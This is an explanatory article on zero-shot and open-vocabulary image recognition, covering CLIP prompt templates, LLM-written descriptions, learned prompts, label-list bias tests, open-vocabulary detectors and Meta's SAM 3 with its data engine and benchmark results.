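Templates also help with ambiguous names. In a dataset of pet photographs, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but the text encoder receives only the name, which could also mean an athlete. Adding "a type of pet" to the template resolves the ambiguity. A template can't help with "crane" in ImageNet, which has one category for the bird and another for the machine. Unless the two categories have different names, they get the same embedding, and every photograph scores the same for both.

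Researchers therefore write templates for each dataset. *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge* (2025) lists commonly used ones, such as "a centered satellite photo of" for satellite images and "a photo of a person doing" for actions. For datasets that require the model to read text or numbers, Radford and colleagues found that putting quotation marks around the characters helped.

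They also combined many templates, such as "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}". The text encoder embeds all K sentences for a category as t₁ to t_K. The user averages these and rescales the result to length 1:

m = (1 / K) Σ t_k, w = m / |m|

The vector w then becomes the category's row in W, so classifying a photograph takes no more computation than with a single template. The similarity between w and the photograph is the average of the sentences' similarities, divided by the length of m. That length is less than 1 whenever the sentences have different embeddings. For instance, if a deer photograph has similarities of 0.31 and 0.29 with two deer sentences, and m has length 0.95, the combined similarity is 0.30 / 0.95 = 0.316, which is higher than either. A plausible reason averaging helps is that the sentences all mention a deer, while the effects of "big" and "small"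 partly cancel out.

On ImageNet, averaging 80 templates added another 3.5 points. Across 36 datasets, templates and averaging together gained almost 5 points over bare names, about as much as Radford and colleagues got from four times the computing power. Plain averaging weights all templates equally, whereas *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (2023) scores each template for the dataset at hand. Templates such as "a photo of the person during" score close to zero on several of its lists.

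These gains depend partly on knowledge of the test. One of the ImageNet templates is "a toy {label}", which helps because ImageNet contains pictures of toys. Zhou, Yang and colleagues point out in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) that CLIP's makers intensively tuned the templates for each dataset, using all of its test categories. The results still count as zero-shot, but a user with a new set of categories may not do as well on the first attempt.

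### Asking a language model what things look like

A template has to suit every category on the list, so it can't mention stripes or beaks. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, got such details from the language model GPT-3. For each category they asked it, "What are useful features for distinguishing a {category name} in a photo?" They turned each answer into a text like "lion, which has tawny or golden fur". A category's score for a photograph x is the average over its texts:

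score(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) Σ over d in D(c) of φ(d, x)

Here D(c) is the set of text descriptions for category c, and φ is CLIP's similarity between a description and the photograph. Because a category's score is an average over its descriptions, the model can still choose "hen" when the bird's beak is out of view. A user can check which descriptions scored highest to get some idea of why the model chose a category.

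With one of the larger CLIP models, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 71.6% with names alone to 75.0% with descriptions. Menon and Vondrick also tested the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, and the word game Wordle, both of which became known only after CLIP's training in February 2021. They mixed a few pictures of each into ImageNet's 50,000 test images and looked at the ten best matches. With descriptions, these included all of the added pictures. With names alone, they included no pictures of Wordle and only one of the ship, with its name visibly painted on it.

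The test is tiny, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it used five pictures of the ship or ten. Still, it shows a way to handle a category that is missing from pre-training. CLIP's training data had no captions about the blocked canal, but CLIP could match the pictures to a description made of words it had learned from other captions. The language model can only provide such a description if someone has written about the category.

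GPT-3 writes its descriptions from the category name alone, so they can be wrong or unhelpful. ImageNet's "Vespa" is a scooter, but GPT-3 described a wasp, which is what the word means in Italian. For "jackfruit" it listed the taste and smell, which a photograph can't show. For "wedding" it mostly put the groom in a tuxedo. Menon and Vondrick edited the wedding description by hand to add clothes such as a dashiki or a kimono, and accuracy rose on wedding photographs they had collected from various cultures. An ordinary classifier would have needed new training data for the same correction.

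*What does a platypus look like?* (Pratt, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar method called CuPL. It uses GPT-3 to write whole sentences, such as "A tree frog looks like a small frog with large eyes", and averages their embeddings, as with templates. For ImageNet, five handwritten questions, each answered ten times, gave 50 sentences per category. Accuracy rose from 75.5% with CLIP's 80 templates to 76.7% with CuPL. Across 15 datasets, average accuracy rose from 73.4% to 74.8%, with the largest gain, 6.5 points, on textures.

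In the same comparison, Menon and Vondrick's method scored 75.0% on ImageNet, slightly below the hand-written templates. Their baseline had been the bare category name, so templates alone would have given much of the improvement they reported.

### Random words do nearly as well

In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) doubted that the content of the descriptions explained the improvement. They began with a fairer baseline, "A photo of a" followed by the category name. On ImageNet, with the smaller CLIP model they used, this cut the gain from descriptions to 1.1 points, compared with the 4.5 points Menon and Vondrick had reported for that model.

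Next they drew a random set of GPT-3's descriptions and gave the same set to every category, so that it could say nothing about how one category differs from another. Most of the gain remained. Finally they replaced the descriptions with random words ("foot loud") and random characters ("jmhj, !J#m"), a method they named WaffleCLIP. These are the averages over eight datasets:

| Text added to the category name | Accuracy |
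|---|---|
| none | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the category | 58.56% |
| the same random descriptions for all categories | 58.16% |
| random words and characters | 58.57% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of a different category | 55.03% |

Roth and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mostly from averaging. Each extra bit of text moves the embedding of "waffle" a little, and the average of 30 such variations is a steadier estimate of the concept than any single one. The variations have to pass through the text encoder, though. When the researchers added random noise directly to the finished embeddings, accuracy did not improve.

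The last row of the table, however, shows that accuracy fell below that of the plain template when categories were given the wrong descriptions. The meaning of a description therefore does affect the text encoder's output, but a correct one seems to add little to what the name already provides. With two other CLIP models, real descriptions slightly outperformed random text, by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

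Roth and colleagues got better results with a much shorter hint. They had GPT-3 name what all the categories in a dataset have in common and put that first, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle". Without any descriptions, this raised average accuracy to 58.96%, even though three of the eight datasets were too general to have a useful common term. On satellite images, where the categories have vague names like "Industrial" and "Residential", accuracy rose from 40.8% to 48.9%. The term's meaning seems to help, and in most datasets replacing it with another dataset's term lowered accuracy. But on the bird dataset, "food" and "land use" both did slightly better than "bird", and nobody has explained why.

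In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) replied with a test that separates the effect of meaning from the effect of averaging. They used the category name only once and removed it from all the descriptions. "Apple pie" then has one text with the name and others without it, such as "crispy brown crust". Random characters can't help under this rule, because they no longer produce variations on the name.

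GPT-3's descriptions hardly helped either. They added 0.1 points of accuracy on ImageNet and on birds, and 2.4 on satellite images, the most of any dataset. Ma and colleagues then took the three most likely names for each photograph and selected descriptions that, on sample photographs with known labels, matched one of the three better than the other two. For example, "sailing through the air" distinguishes an albatross from a penguin, but being a seabird does not. Five selected descriptions per category raised accuracy by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 2.1 on birds.

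Their most striking result came from leaving the category name out of the score. Accuracy on ImageNet was then 11.7% with descriptions from another language model, Llama 3, and 50.1% with a selection of those descriptions. The comparison looks uneven, because the names had already narrowed the choice to three candidates for the selected descriptions. Random descriptions scored 0.08%, about what guessing among all 1,000 categories would give, which suggests they were tested without that shortlist.

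So the reply only partly defends descriptions. Their meaning can help, but finding the useful ones required labelled photographs, so the method no longer works from words alone. Two later studies are consistent with this. *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) attributes its gains to selecting the most informative descriptions, not to adding text as such. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) suggests that part of the problem is that CLIP perceives fine-grained features poorly. For someone who has only a list of names, a good template that includes a word for the general kind of thing takes less effort than descriptions and works about as well.

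### Letting training write the prompt

A user who has some labelled photographs can let training find the template. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) introduced this method as CoOp, short for Context Optimization. In place of the words "a photo of a", the text encoder receives a few vectors of adjustable numbers, followed by the category name:

prompt for category i = v₁, v₂, …, v_M, name_i

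Training on labelled photographs leaves both of CLIP's encoders fixed and adjusts only the vectors v₁ to v_M, so that the right name gets a higher probability. All categories share these vectors, so the user can still put a new name after them.

Zhou and colleagues tested how well that works. They split the categories of each of 11 datasets into two halves, trained the prompt on 16 photographs per base category, and then tested the base and novel categories separately. They used four vectors, with the embeddings of "a photo of a" as the starting point. The averages were:

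| Prompt | Base categories | Novel categories |
|---|---|---|
| hand-written | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| learned (CoOp) | 82.7% | 63.2% |
| learned, adjusted to each photograph (CoCoOp) | 80.5% | 71.7% |

Tuning CLIP's prompt with CoOp raised accuracy by 13 points on the categories used for training and lowered it by 11 points on the others. On novel categories, accuracy fell from 59.9% to 41.2% for textures and from 36.3% to 22.3% for aircraft. CLIP could already recognise many of these novel categories before the tuning.

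The reason is that training tests the vectors only on the base categories. If those are "dog" and "bicycle", training moves the vectors in any direction that separates photographs of dogs from those of bicycles. The same vectors are also placed before the word "deer", so its embedding moves too, but the training set has no deer photographs to check whether it has moved the wrong way. The map from images to words in *DeViSE* had a similar weakness.

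Zhou and colleagues' remedy, CoCoOp, adds a small network that produces one more vector from the image embedding. The model adds this vector to each of the four learned vectors, so every photograph gets its own prompt, which depends less on the base categories. CoCoOp recovered most of the lost accuracy on average, but reached only 23.7% on aircraft. It is also slower, because the text encoder has to process the names again for every photograph and the user can no longer store W.

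Later methods try to keep the prompt from drifting. According to the survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025), KgCoOp holds the learned prompt close to the default one, ProGrad restricts the direction of the training updates, and other methods use separate prompts for base and novel categories. *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) still found a trade-off between base and novel accuracy in most of the five methods it examined. The paper's addition, which adapts the prompt to the categories, raised the average accuracy of all five on both base and novel categories, though it did little for most of them on the pet dataset.

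*Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the trade-off between base and novel accuracy to training one prompt for both. Improving accuracy on the base categories fits the prompt to them, while accuracy on novel categories benefits from staying near CLIP's original embeddings, and these aims conflict by the end of training. The method trains a separate prompt for each aim and combines their text embeddings in a fixed proportion at inference. Across 11 datasets, it balanced base and novel accuracy better than the earlier method it was compared with. The paper also derives, for an idealised model, a minimum loss on novel categories that grows with the information the prompt carries about the base labels.

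Another drawback of learned vectors is that they may not correspond to any words. *Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Vision-Language Models* (2023) instead used a language model to search for readable templates and found, for example, "An image of a {} with bright and natural lighting" for ImageNet. Templates found using one CLIP model also beat "a photo of a" on other CLIP models, but CoOp's vectors did not do so consistently.

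### Choosing what goes on the list

Even when a text is well worded, the result depends on which other texts are in the list. Radford and colleagues wrote captions for 515 images from surveillance cameras and gave the model at least six to choose from for each image. It chose correctly 91.8% of the time. They then added a caption that was nearly right, such as "parking lot with red car" for a lot with a white car. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and the model picked the nearly right caption 40.7% of the time.

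The consequences are more serious when the list describes people. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) call the choice of categories "class design" and note that any developer can define a category and will get some result. The CLIP paper gives the example of asking the model to find shoplifters in photographs from a department store.

Both papers describe the same experiment, which used 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by age, gender and race. The researchers made a list of 14 ordinary labels by combining FairFace's seven race categories with its two genders, then added "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

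CLIP gave 4.9% of the photographs one of the four non-human labels. For people whom FairFace categorises as Black, the figure was 14.4%, about twice the next-highest rate. CLIP gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. These labels were most common for people in the White and Indian categories (24.9% and 24.4%), compared with 16.4% for Black and 1.3% for East Asian people. A face cannot show that somebody is a thief, so all of the crime-related labels were unfounded.

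People under 20 were the most likely to get either kind of label. The researchers therefore ran the test again with one more word on the list, "child". The share of photographs with a crime-related or non-human label changed as follows:

| Age | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |

Both runs used the same model and photographs. The results probably differed because the original list described everyone as a man or a woman, which fits a six-year-old poorly, and softmax divides all the probability among the listed labels. Adding "child" provided a better match, but it did not remove the association between some faces and the word "criminal", as the figures for adults show. Removing the seven added labels would have prevented all of these errors, and it is hard to think of a legitimate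 use that needs those labels.

The labels a classifier returns also depend on the probability cut-off. Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations, and kept every label above the cut-off. At 4%, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. An even split across 300 labels would give each one 0.33%, so the lower cut-off admits labels with probabilities barely above chance. A developer who wants more tags for each photograph might well choose the lower cut-off.

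They describe these tests as exploratory, and the rates apply to one model and one list. Some of the results have changed with newer models. *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of selecting training data, repeated the face test with its own best models. These models gave non-human labels to at most 0.1% of any group, but still gave crime-related labels to a significant share of people. Researchers continue to run such tests on CLIP itself. *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (2025), for example, includes "fraudster" and "liar" among its labels for photographs of faces.

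Small changes to the photograph can also affect how likely the model finds each label on the list. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) describes a test with the labels "man", "woman", "missing person" and "suspected murderer". Drawing a circle around one of the two people in an ordinary photograph made the last two labels more likely, though the researchers showed this with only one photograph. They suspect that CLIP's training data included police footage and missing-person notices with circled faces, but they could not check the data.

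## How unseen objects are located and outlined

A detector has to find each object as well as name it, and a segmentation model has to produce a mask, the exact pixels the object covers. Captions and category names rarely include an object's location, so most open-vocabulary detectors still learn to draw boxes from a limited set of labelled categories. But this training also teaches a detector to ignore anything without a box in the training images.

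### Why unlabelled objects become background

Many detectors work in two stages. The proposal stage estimates which of thousands of candidate boxes contain an object of any kind. It is class-agnostic, meaning it finds objects without naming them. The naming stage computes an embedding for each remaining box and compares it with the category names. Many of these boxes still contain only grass or a piece of wall, so the detector also needs "background" as a possible answer.

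Detectors learn what background looks like by elimination. In training, a candidate box that overlaps well with a hand-drawn box takes that box's label, and all other candidates count as background. Suppose a training photo shows a dog and a deer, but only the dog has a box because "deer" is a novel category. If the naming stage scores the deer at 1.5 for "dog" and 2.0 for "background", softmax gives "background" a probability of 62%, and training pushes this towards 100%. When a user later adds the word "deer", its text embedding is unaffected, but the detector has learned to represent deer more like grass. The proposal stage has also learned to treat deer as background, and if it drops the deer, the naming stage can't recover it. CLIP avoids this problem because its training never labels part of a photo as background.

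*Partition, Refine, and Detect* describes a detector, PR-OVD, that keeps base categories, novel categories and background in separate parts of the embedding space. When training pushed all three apart, average precision (AP) on COCO's novel categories was 45.6. It rose to 47.4 when training no longer pushed novel categories away from background. The researchers attribute the gain to unlabelled novel objects in some "background" regions, which meant the push had partly hindered detection of the objects it was meant to help detect.

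VLDet, a detector from Zhang, Simoulin and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Object Detection through Multi-Level Fine-Grained Visual-Language Alignment*, changes the proposal stage instead. It uses category names to decide whether a region v contains an object at all:

objectness = ( average over object names i of cos(v, t(i)) − cos(v, t) ) / τ

Here t(i) is the embedding of a name and τ is a temperature. For example, a deer might have similarities of 0.22, 0.14 and 0.12 with "dog", "car" and "bicycle", which average 0.16, and a similarity of 0.10 with "background". The difference is positive, so the deer counts as an object even though "deer" is not among the names. However, training still treats only the hand-drawn boxes as correct, so an unlabelled deer in a training photo pushes the score towards background.

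### Names for regions that nobody labelled

One way to counteract this is to copy CLIP's embeddings into the detector. A user could cut out every proposed box and run CLIP on each piece, but that would take hundreds of runs per photo. ViLD, a detector from 2021, does this work during training. CLIP's image encoder computes an embedding v for each cut-out box, and the detector learns to produce nearly the same embedding r from its own features. With M boxes, the loss is:

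loss = (1 / M) Σ over boxes i of |r(i) − v(i)|

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between entries. The detector also learns from the base categories' labels. In the photo of the dog and the deer, the copying loss moves the embedding of the deer's region towards CLIP's embedding of a deer, even though nobody has labelled the deer. This works only if the proposal stage produces a box around the deer. Zhang and colleagues also note that such methods still depend on what CLIP learned from whole images. CLIP may recognise half a deer as easily as a whole one, so recognising the deer does not help the detector place the box.

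Captions can serve the same purpose without CLIP, as in the detector by Zareian and colleagues, often called OVR-CNN. A caption that mentions a deer doesn't give its location in the photo, so the model has to learn during training which region matches the word.

Labels for whole images are simpler to use than captions. Detic, from 2022, trains its naming stage on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories. Some earlier methods gave an image's label to whichever box scored highest for it, so early mistakes reinforced themselves. Detic gives the label to the largest proposed box, assuming that the labelled object fills much of the picture. It still learns to place boxes only from ordinary detection data.

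### Matching phrases to regions

GLIP, also from 2022, treats detection as a language task. The model takes the category names as one piece of text, such as "deer. dog. bicycle.", and scores every region of the image against every word. Data already existed for a similar task called phrase grounding, in which annotators draw a box around the thing each phrase of a caption refers to. Because a list of category names is also text, GLIP can learn from this data and ordinary detection data together. It also learns from a large number of captioned web images with pseudo-labels, which are boxes drawn by a model instead of a person.

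GLIP mixes image and text early through cross-attention, in which each region's embedding takes in information from the words and each word's embedding takes in information from the regions. This lets the model look for what the user asked for. But the embedding of "deer" now depends on the photo, so the user can no longer compute the text embeddings once and store them. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a long list of category names may exceed the text encoder's maximum length, for example 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The 1,203 category names in LVIS exceed that limit.

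Grounding DINO combines phrase matching with DETR, a type of detector that has no separate proposal stage. DETR starts with a fixed number of vectors, or slots. Each slot gathers information from the image and produces either one box or nothing. Training pairs every true box with exactly one slot, so the model learns not to detect the same object twice. Grounding DINO starts its slots from the parts of the image that best match the text.

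The number of phrases in the text can greatly affect detection. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) compared their own system with Grounding DINO and a similar detector, LLMDet. Both detectors did much better with many phrases at once than with one at a time, so the researchers gave them 30 per request in the main test. The detectors probably do better with many phrases because they learned mostly from texts in which some phrase fits the picture. If "deer" is the only phrase, they tend to find a deer even when there is none.

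### Detectors that label their own training images

Hand-drawn boxes are scarce, so a detector can also be trained on boxes from an earlier detector, a method called self-training. For OWLv2, an existing open-vocabulary detector searched web images for words from each image's caption, and its confident detections became training boxes for the new model. If the caption is "a deer in the mist", the first detector looks for a deer, and the new model may get a box for a category that no annotator labelled. But if the first detector misses the deer, the deer is again treated as background, and if it mistakes a bush for the deer, the new model learns to label the bush as a deer.

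After self-training, further training on hand-drawn boxes can improve a detector's results on photographs but worsen them on other kinds of images. Carion and colleagues tested two versions of OWLv2. One relied on self-training, and the other combined that version's weights with those of a copy trained further on the base categories of LVIS. The combined version had higher AP on COCO's photographs (46.1 against 38.2) but far lower AP on a companion test with sketches, cartoons and paintings of COCO's categories (23.9 against 42.4).

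### From boxes to outlines

Open-vocabulary segmentation can start from masks or from pixels. In the mask approach, a class-agnostic model first divides the image into candidate masks. The system then computes one embedding for each mask, for instance by averaging the features inside it, and compares that embedding with those of the category names. Two deer side by side get separate masks, so a user can count them. But if the model never proposes a mask for a puddle on a warehouse floor, typing "spilled liquid" won't find it.

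Pixel-embedding methods such as dino.txt give every pixel or small patch its own embedding and label it with the most similar name on the list. There is no proposal stage that could miss the puddle, but the two deer merge into a single area labelled "deer". Anything not on the list also gets a listed name unless the user sets a minimum score.

Many current models combine the two approaches. A slot produces a vector q for one object, and the model compares it with the features f(x, y) of every pixel:

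mask(x, y) = σ( q · f(x, y) )

Here σ is the sigmoid, as in SigLIP, and pixels with values above 0.5 belong to the object. The slots separate one deer from another, and the pixel features provide the edges.

A common score for labelling pixels divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area, then averages the result over categories. On the photo collection ADE20K, a segmentation version of PR-OVD scored 36.4% with 150 category names and 14.7% with 847. Meta's SAM 3 scored 39.0% and 13.8%. Each model's developers reported its scores. The scores drop both because the second list is longer and because it contains rarer categories.

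### Base and novel categories in COCO and LVIS

Researchers compare open-vocabulary detectors mainly on two datasets, COCO and LVIS. The COCO split, from Zareian and colleagues, has 48 base and 17 novel categories. The LVIS split, introduced with ViLD, has 866 base categories and treats the 337 rarest as novel. COCO scores are for boxes and require an overlap with the true box of at least one half. LVIS scores are usually for masks and average over this and stricter overlap thresholds, so the two columns below aren't on the same scale.

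| Detector | AP on COCO's novel categories | AP on LVIS's novel categories |
|---|---|---|
| F-VLM (2023) | 28.0 | 18.6 |
| CLIPSelf (2024) | 44.3 | 34.9 |
| Det-Agent (2026) | 39.6 | 21.8 |
| PR-OVD (2026) | 47.4 | 37.0 |
| VLDet (2026) | 58.7 | 24.8 |

The results for PR-OVD and VLDet are self-reported, and the others come from the list in *Partition, Refine, and Detect*. Such lists should be read with some caution. This list gives the detector of Zareian and colleagues 17.5 on COCO's novel categories, but their own paper reports 22.8 with both groups in the query set. It also gives PR-OVD a smaller image encoder than the paper's text describes.

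The detectors also differ in what information they receive about the novel categories before the test. PR-OVD is given their names during training, which is common practice. For each name, the language model GPT-4o writes a description and an image generator makes a picture, and PR-OVD trains on the picture in place of real examples. These pictures raised its COCO score from 46.2 to 47.4, so they aren't the main reason for its result. If a user types in a new category after training, the detector won't have trained on a picture made for it.

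Another test in the same paper comes closer to that situation. The researchers trained PR-OVD on LVIS, then tested it on two other datasets, changing only the list of category names. It reached an AP of 63.3 on COCO and 24.1 on Objects365, a collection with boxes for 365 everyday categories. A detector trained on each dataset's own labels reached 67.6 and 38.6. LVIS uses COCO's photos and covers nearly all of its categories, which makes the small gap on COCO less impressive.

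VLDet's 58.7 on COCO is harder to interpret. Its pre-training used Objects365, which has boxes for dogs, cats and knives, all of them novel categories in the COCO test. Unless researchers remove such boxes first, "novel" means only that the labels are missing from COCO's own training data. On LVIS, Zhang and colleagues report raising the previous best from 23.2 to 24.8, but *Partition, Refine, and Detect* lists a detector from 2023 with 32.1. The two papers evidently use different baselines. Scores on these benchmarks have risen greatly since 2021, but a lead of a few points between detectors with different encoders and training data is weak evidence of which method is better.

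### How SAM 3 separates "whether" from "where"

SAM 3, which Meta released in 2025, takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in an image or short video. Earlier SAM models outlined whatever the user clicked on. SAM 3 uses Meta's Perception Encoder, which was pre-trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs. A DETR-type detector processes the encoder's output using 200 slots, each of which predicts whether its region matches the phrase.

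Asking SAM 3 to find the objects that match a given phrase largely avoids the background problem. A detector that learns to call a deer "background" learns something false, whereas SAM 3, given the phrase "dog", correctly learns that the deer is not a dog. However, someone has to check for each phrase that every matching object in the photo has a mask, or that the photo contains no match.

Whether a photo contains any deer may depend on the whole scene, while placing an outline depends on local detail. SAM 3 therefore has an extra vector, the presence token, which estimates the probability that the phrase applies anywhere in the image. The slots only estimate whether their own region matches, assuming that it does. The model multiplies the two:

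final score = match score × presence score

Suppose a user asks for "deer" and the photo shows only a large brown dog. The dog's region might get a match score of 0.9, because it is the most deer-like thing in the picture. If the presence score, which rates whether the photo contains a deer at all, is 0.1, SAM 3 multiplies the two to get a final score of 0.09 and outlines nothing. In a photo with a real deer and a presence score of 0.95, the same match score gives 0.86. Training adjusts the match scores only on images that contain what the phrase describes. On other images, it adjusts only the presence score.

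### The data engine

SAM 3 needed far more checked examples than existed, so Meta built what the paper calls a data engine, a system of people and models that produces them. A captioning model describes an image, and a second model picks out the noun phrases. A detector then proposes masks for each phrase. Each proposal gets one check for whether the masks are accurate and match the phrase, and another for whether they cover every matching object. People correct the masks that fail.

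At first, people did all the checking, which covered 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. The researchers used these decisions to fine-tune Llama 3.2, a language model that accepts images, to check both the masks and their completeness. It agreed with the majority of annotators on masks 77.7% of the time and on completeness 81.1% of the time, compared with 75% and 81.8% for a single human annotator. With models doing most of the checking, the next phase added 122 million pairs.

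A third phase added 19.5 million pairs and widened the range of subjects using a catalogue of 22.4 million concepts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. The last phase added 52,500 videos. The researchers repeatedly retrained SAM 3 on the new data and used it to propose the next masks, so people spent more and more of their time on the cases it got wrong.

The checked image collection has 5.2 million images, 4 million different phrases and 52 million masks. A synthetic collection, which no person checked, has another 1.4 billion masks. In a trial with food concepts, the average time per image-phrase pair fell from 90 seconds for an unaided annotator to 23 seconds with the system. Most of the time saved was on phrases that didn't apply to the image, which took 71 seconds without the system and 6 with it.

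Such phrases make up 88.5% of the pairs in the checked collection, and many are hard negatives. For a photo of a "gray Siamese cat", the system looks up related concepts, such as "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua", or asks a language model for things that look similar. It keeps a phrase only if the current SAM 3 wrongly outlines the cat in response. The researchers also include slurs and judgements such as "a smart person", for which SAM 3 should outline nothing, whoever is in the picture.

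### A score for finding and for leaving alone

Average precision (AP) doesn't suit a test with tens of thousands of phrases, because most phrases occur only once and the average is largely noise. AP also measures how well a model ranks its detections, but not whether a score of 0.5 means the same thing from one phrase to the next, which matters because users need a fixed cut-off. Carion and colleagues count only detections that score above 0.5 and combine two measures.

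One measure concerns the outlines in images where the phrase applies. With TP for correct masks, FP for wrong ones and FN for missed objects:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If a photo shows four deer and the model outlines three of them and a bush, F1 is 6 / (6 + 1 + 1) = 0.75. The researchers add up the counts over all such images, calculate F1 at ten levels of required overlap from 50% to 95%, and call the average pmF1.

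The other measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), concerns whether the model outlines anything at all in the right images. A value of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The counts are now of images, and TN stands for images that the model correctly leaves alone:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )

Suppose that 16 of 100 images contain deer. A model finds deer in 14 of them, but also in 20 of the other 84. Its MCC is (14 · 64 − 20 · 2) / √(34 · 16 · 84 · 66) = 0.49. If it cuts the false alarms from 20 to 4, its MCC rises to 0.79. The overall score, classification-gated F1, is the product:

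cgF1 = 100 × pmF1 × MCC

With a pmF1 of 0.65, fewer false alarms would raise this model's cgF1 from 32 to 51, although its outlines haven't changed.

### What SAM 3 achieved, and why

Meta's main test, SA-Co/Gold, has about 52,000 phrases, and 84% of its image-phrase pairs are negative. These are the results for outlining, with pmF1 written as a percentage:

| System | MCC | pmF1 | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
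| people (estimate) | 0.94 | 77.0 | 72.8 |
| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 66.1 | 54.1 |
| OWLv2, combined version | 0.57 | 42.0 | 24.6 |
| DINO-X | 0.38 | 55.2 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 46.1 | 13.0 |
| Grounding DINO, small version | 0.15 | 16.2 | 3.3 |

SAM 3 scored more than double its best competitor and reached 74% of estimated human performance. DINO-X produced better outlines than OWLv2 but scored lower overall because it was wrong more often about whether the object was present.

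Hard negatives had the same kind of effect within SAM 3. In shorter training runs, increasing them from 0 to 30 per image raised the MCC from 0.44 to 0.68 and overall cgF1 from 28.3 to 43.0, while pmF1 hardly changed (62.4 and 62.8). Without hard negatives, the model outlined objects about as well, but it often outlined something when it should have outlined nothing. The presence token had a much smaller effect. It raised cgF1 from 50.7 to 52.2 by improving the MCC from 0.77 to 0.82, but made the outlines slightly worse.

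Most of SAM 3's lead seems to come from its data. A lighter version trained only on existing public datasets, with added negatives, scored 23.7, close to OWLv2. Adding the synthetic and the checked collections doubled this to 47.4. The choice of encoder also mattered. A test version scored 43.2 with Perception Encoder and its own text encoder, 38.1 when a separately trained text encoder replaced that one, and 35.3 when DINOv2, which learned from images alone, also replaced Perception Encoder. Captions therefore helped both the image features and their link to words on this task.

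Meta produced these results on its own test, and several details favour SAM 3. Only 7% of the phrases in SA-Co/Gold were missing from SAM 3's checked, external and video training data, so this part of the benchmark mostly tests familiar phrases on new images. In another part, SA-Co/Bronze, 57% of the phrases were new. SAM 3 scored 42.6 there and the best competitor scored 12.5, which is better evidence that SAM 3 can handle new phrases. But SAM 3 had also trained on images from all five collections used in SA-Co/Bronze.

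The human score depends on which annotators are compared. Three people annotated each phrase that applied to an image, and they often disagreed, for example about whether a car was a Jeep. The human estimate uses the two annotators who agreed most in each case, and SAM 3's score likewise uses whichever of the three annotations it matches best. On the part of the test with three annotations, people scored 76.2 by this method, but 55.5 when the researchers picked two annotators at random.

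SAM 3 reached a mask AP of 48.5 on LVIS, an older test from outside Meta, without training on LVIS labels. The previous best under that condition was 38.5. Both scores cover all LVIS categories, so they aren't comparable with the scores for novel categories above.

### Where the words run out

Without further training, SAM 3 did no better than the older detector Grounding DINO on RF100-VL, a group of 100 datasets from specialised fields. SAM 3's AP was 15.2, against 15.7 for Grounding DINO. SAM 3 scored 24.0 on aerial images, 9.0 on industrial ones and 2.6 on medical ones. Carion and colleagues attribute the result to unusual category names that are specific to particular datasets. They also report that SAM 3 handles aircraft types, medical terms and thermal images poorly.

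SAM 3's average rose to 36.5 with ten training examples, ahead of Grounding DINO's 33.7, and to 61.6 with all the training data. It could evidently learn to find many of these objects quickly from examples, so part of what it lacked was the link between their names and their appearance. This ability to learn from examples doesn't help a user who has only an object's name.

A user can sometimes make up for a missing word by drawing a box around one example of the object. On SA-Co/Gold, SAM 3's pmF1 was 66.4 with the phrase alone and 74.6 with the phrase and an example. Someone must already have found the object in an image to provide the example.

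The researchers also tested whether SAM 3 could learn a new field without human labels. They withheld food and drink from the training of both SAM 3 and the models that check its masks. Then they collected pictures of particular foods and had SAM 3 outline the foods using broader terms it already recognised. They trained it further on three versions of these masks: unchecked, checked by the models, and checked and corrected by people.

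The unchecked masks helped only a little. The model-checked masks did slightly worse than the human-checked ones at first, but caught up as their number grew when half of the training data came from the general human-checked collection. Without that data, the model-checked masks stayed further behind.

In a separate comparison, a lighter model trained only on public datasets had a cgF1 of 20.5 on food and drink. Synthetic data from general web captions raised this to 30.1, and the full human-checked collection, which includes food, raised it to 53.3, compared with 77.3 for people.

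The experiment shows an inexpensive way to extend a detector to a field its owner has chosen. Food was unseen only in that SAM 3 had no masks for it, since Perception Encoder's 5.4 billion image-text pairs almost certainly included plenty of food. Someone also had to list the concepts, find pictures and retrain the model, which nobody can do for an object that appears unexpectedly in front of a vehicle.

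### Boxes written as text

General multimodal models, such as Google's Gemini, can locate objects without a dedicated detector. When asked for deer, such a model writes the corner coordinates of each box in turn as text, for example "deer: 120, 340, 560, 700". It can also take a request like "the deer closest to the fence", whereas SAM 3 accepts only a noun with one or two attributes. But a program has to extract the numbers from the reply, and Carion and colleagues had to repeat some requests to Gemini because of errors in its output. The coordinates also don't automatically come with a confidence score that a user could set a cut-off for.

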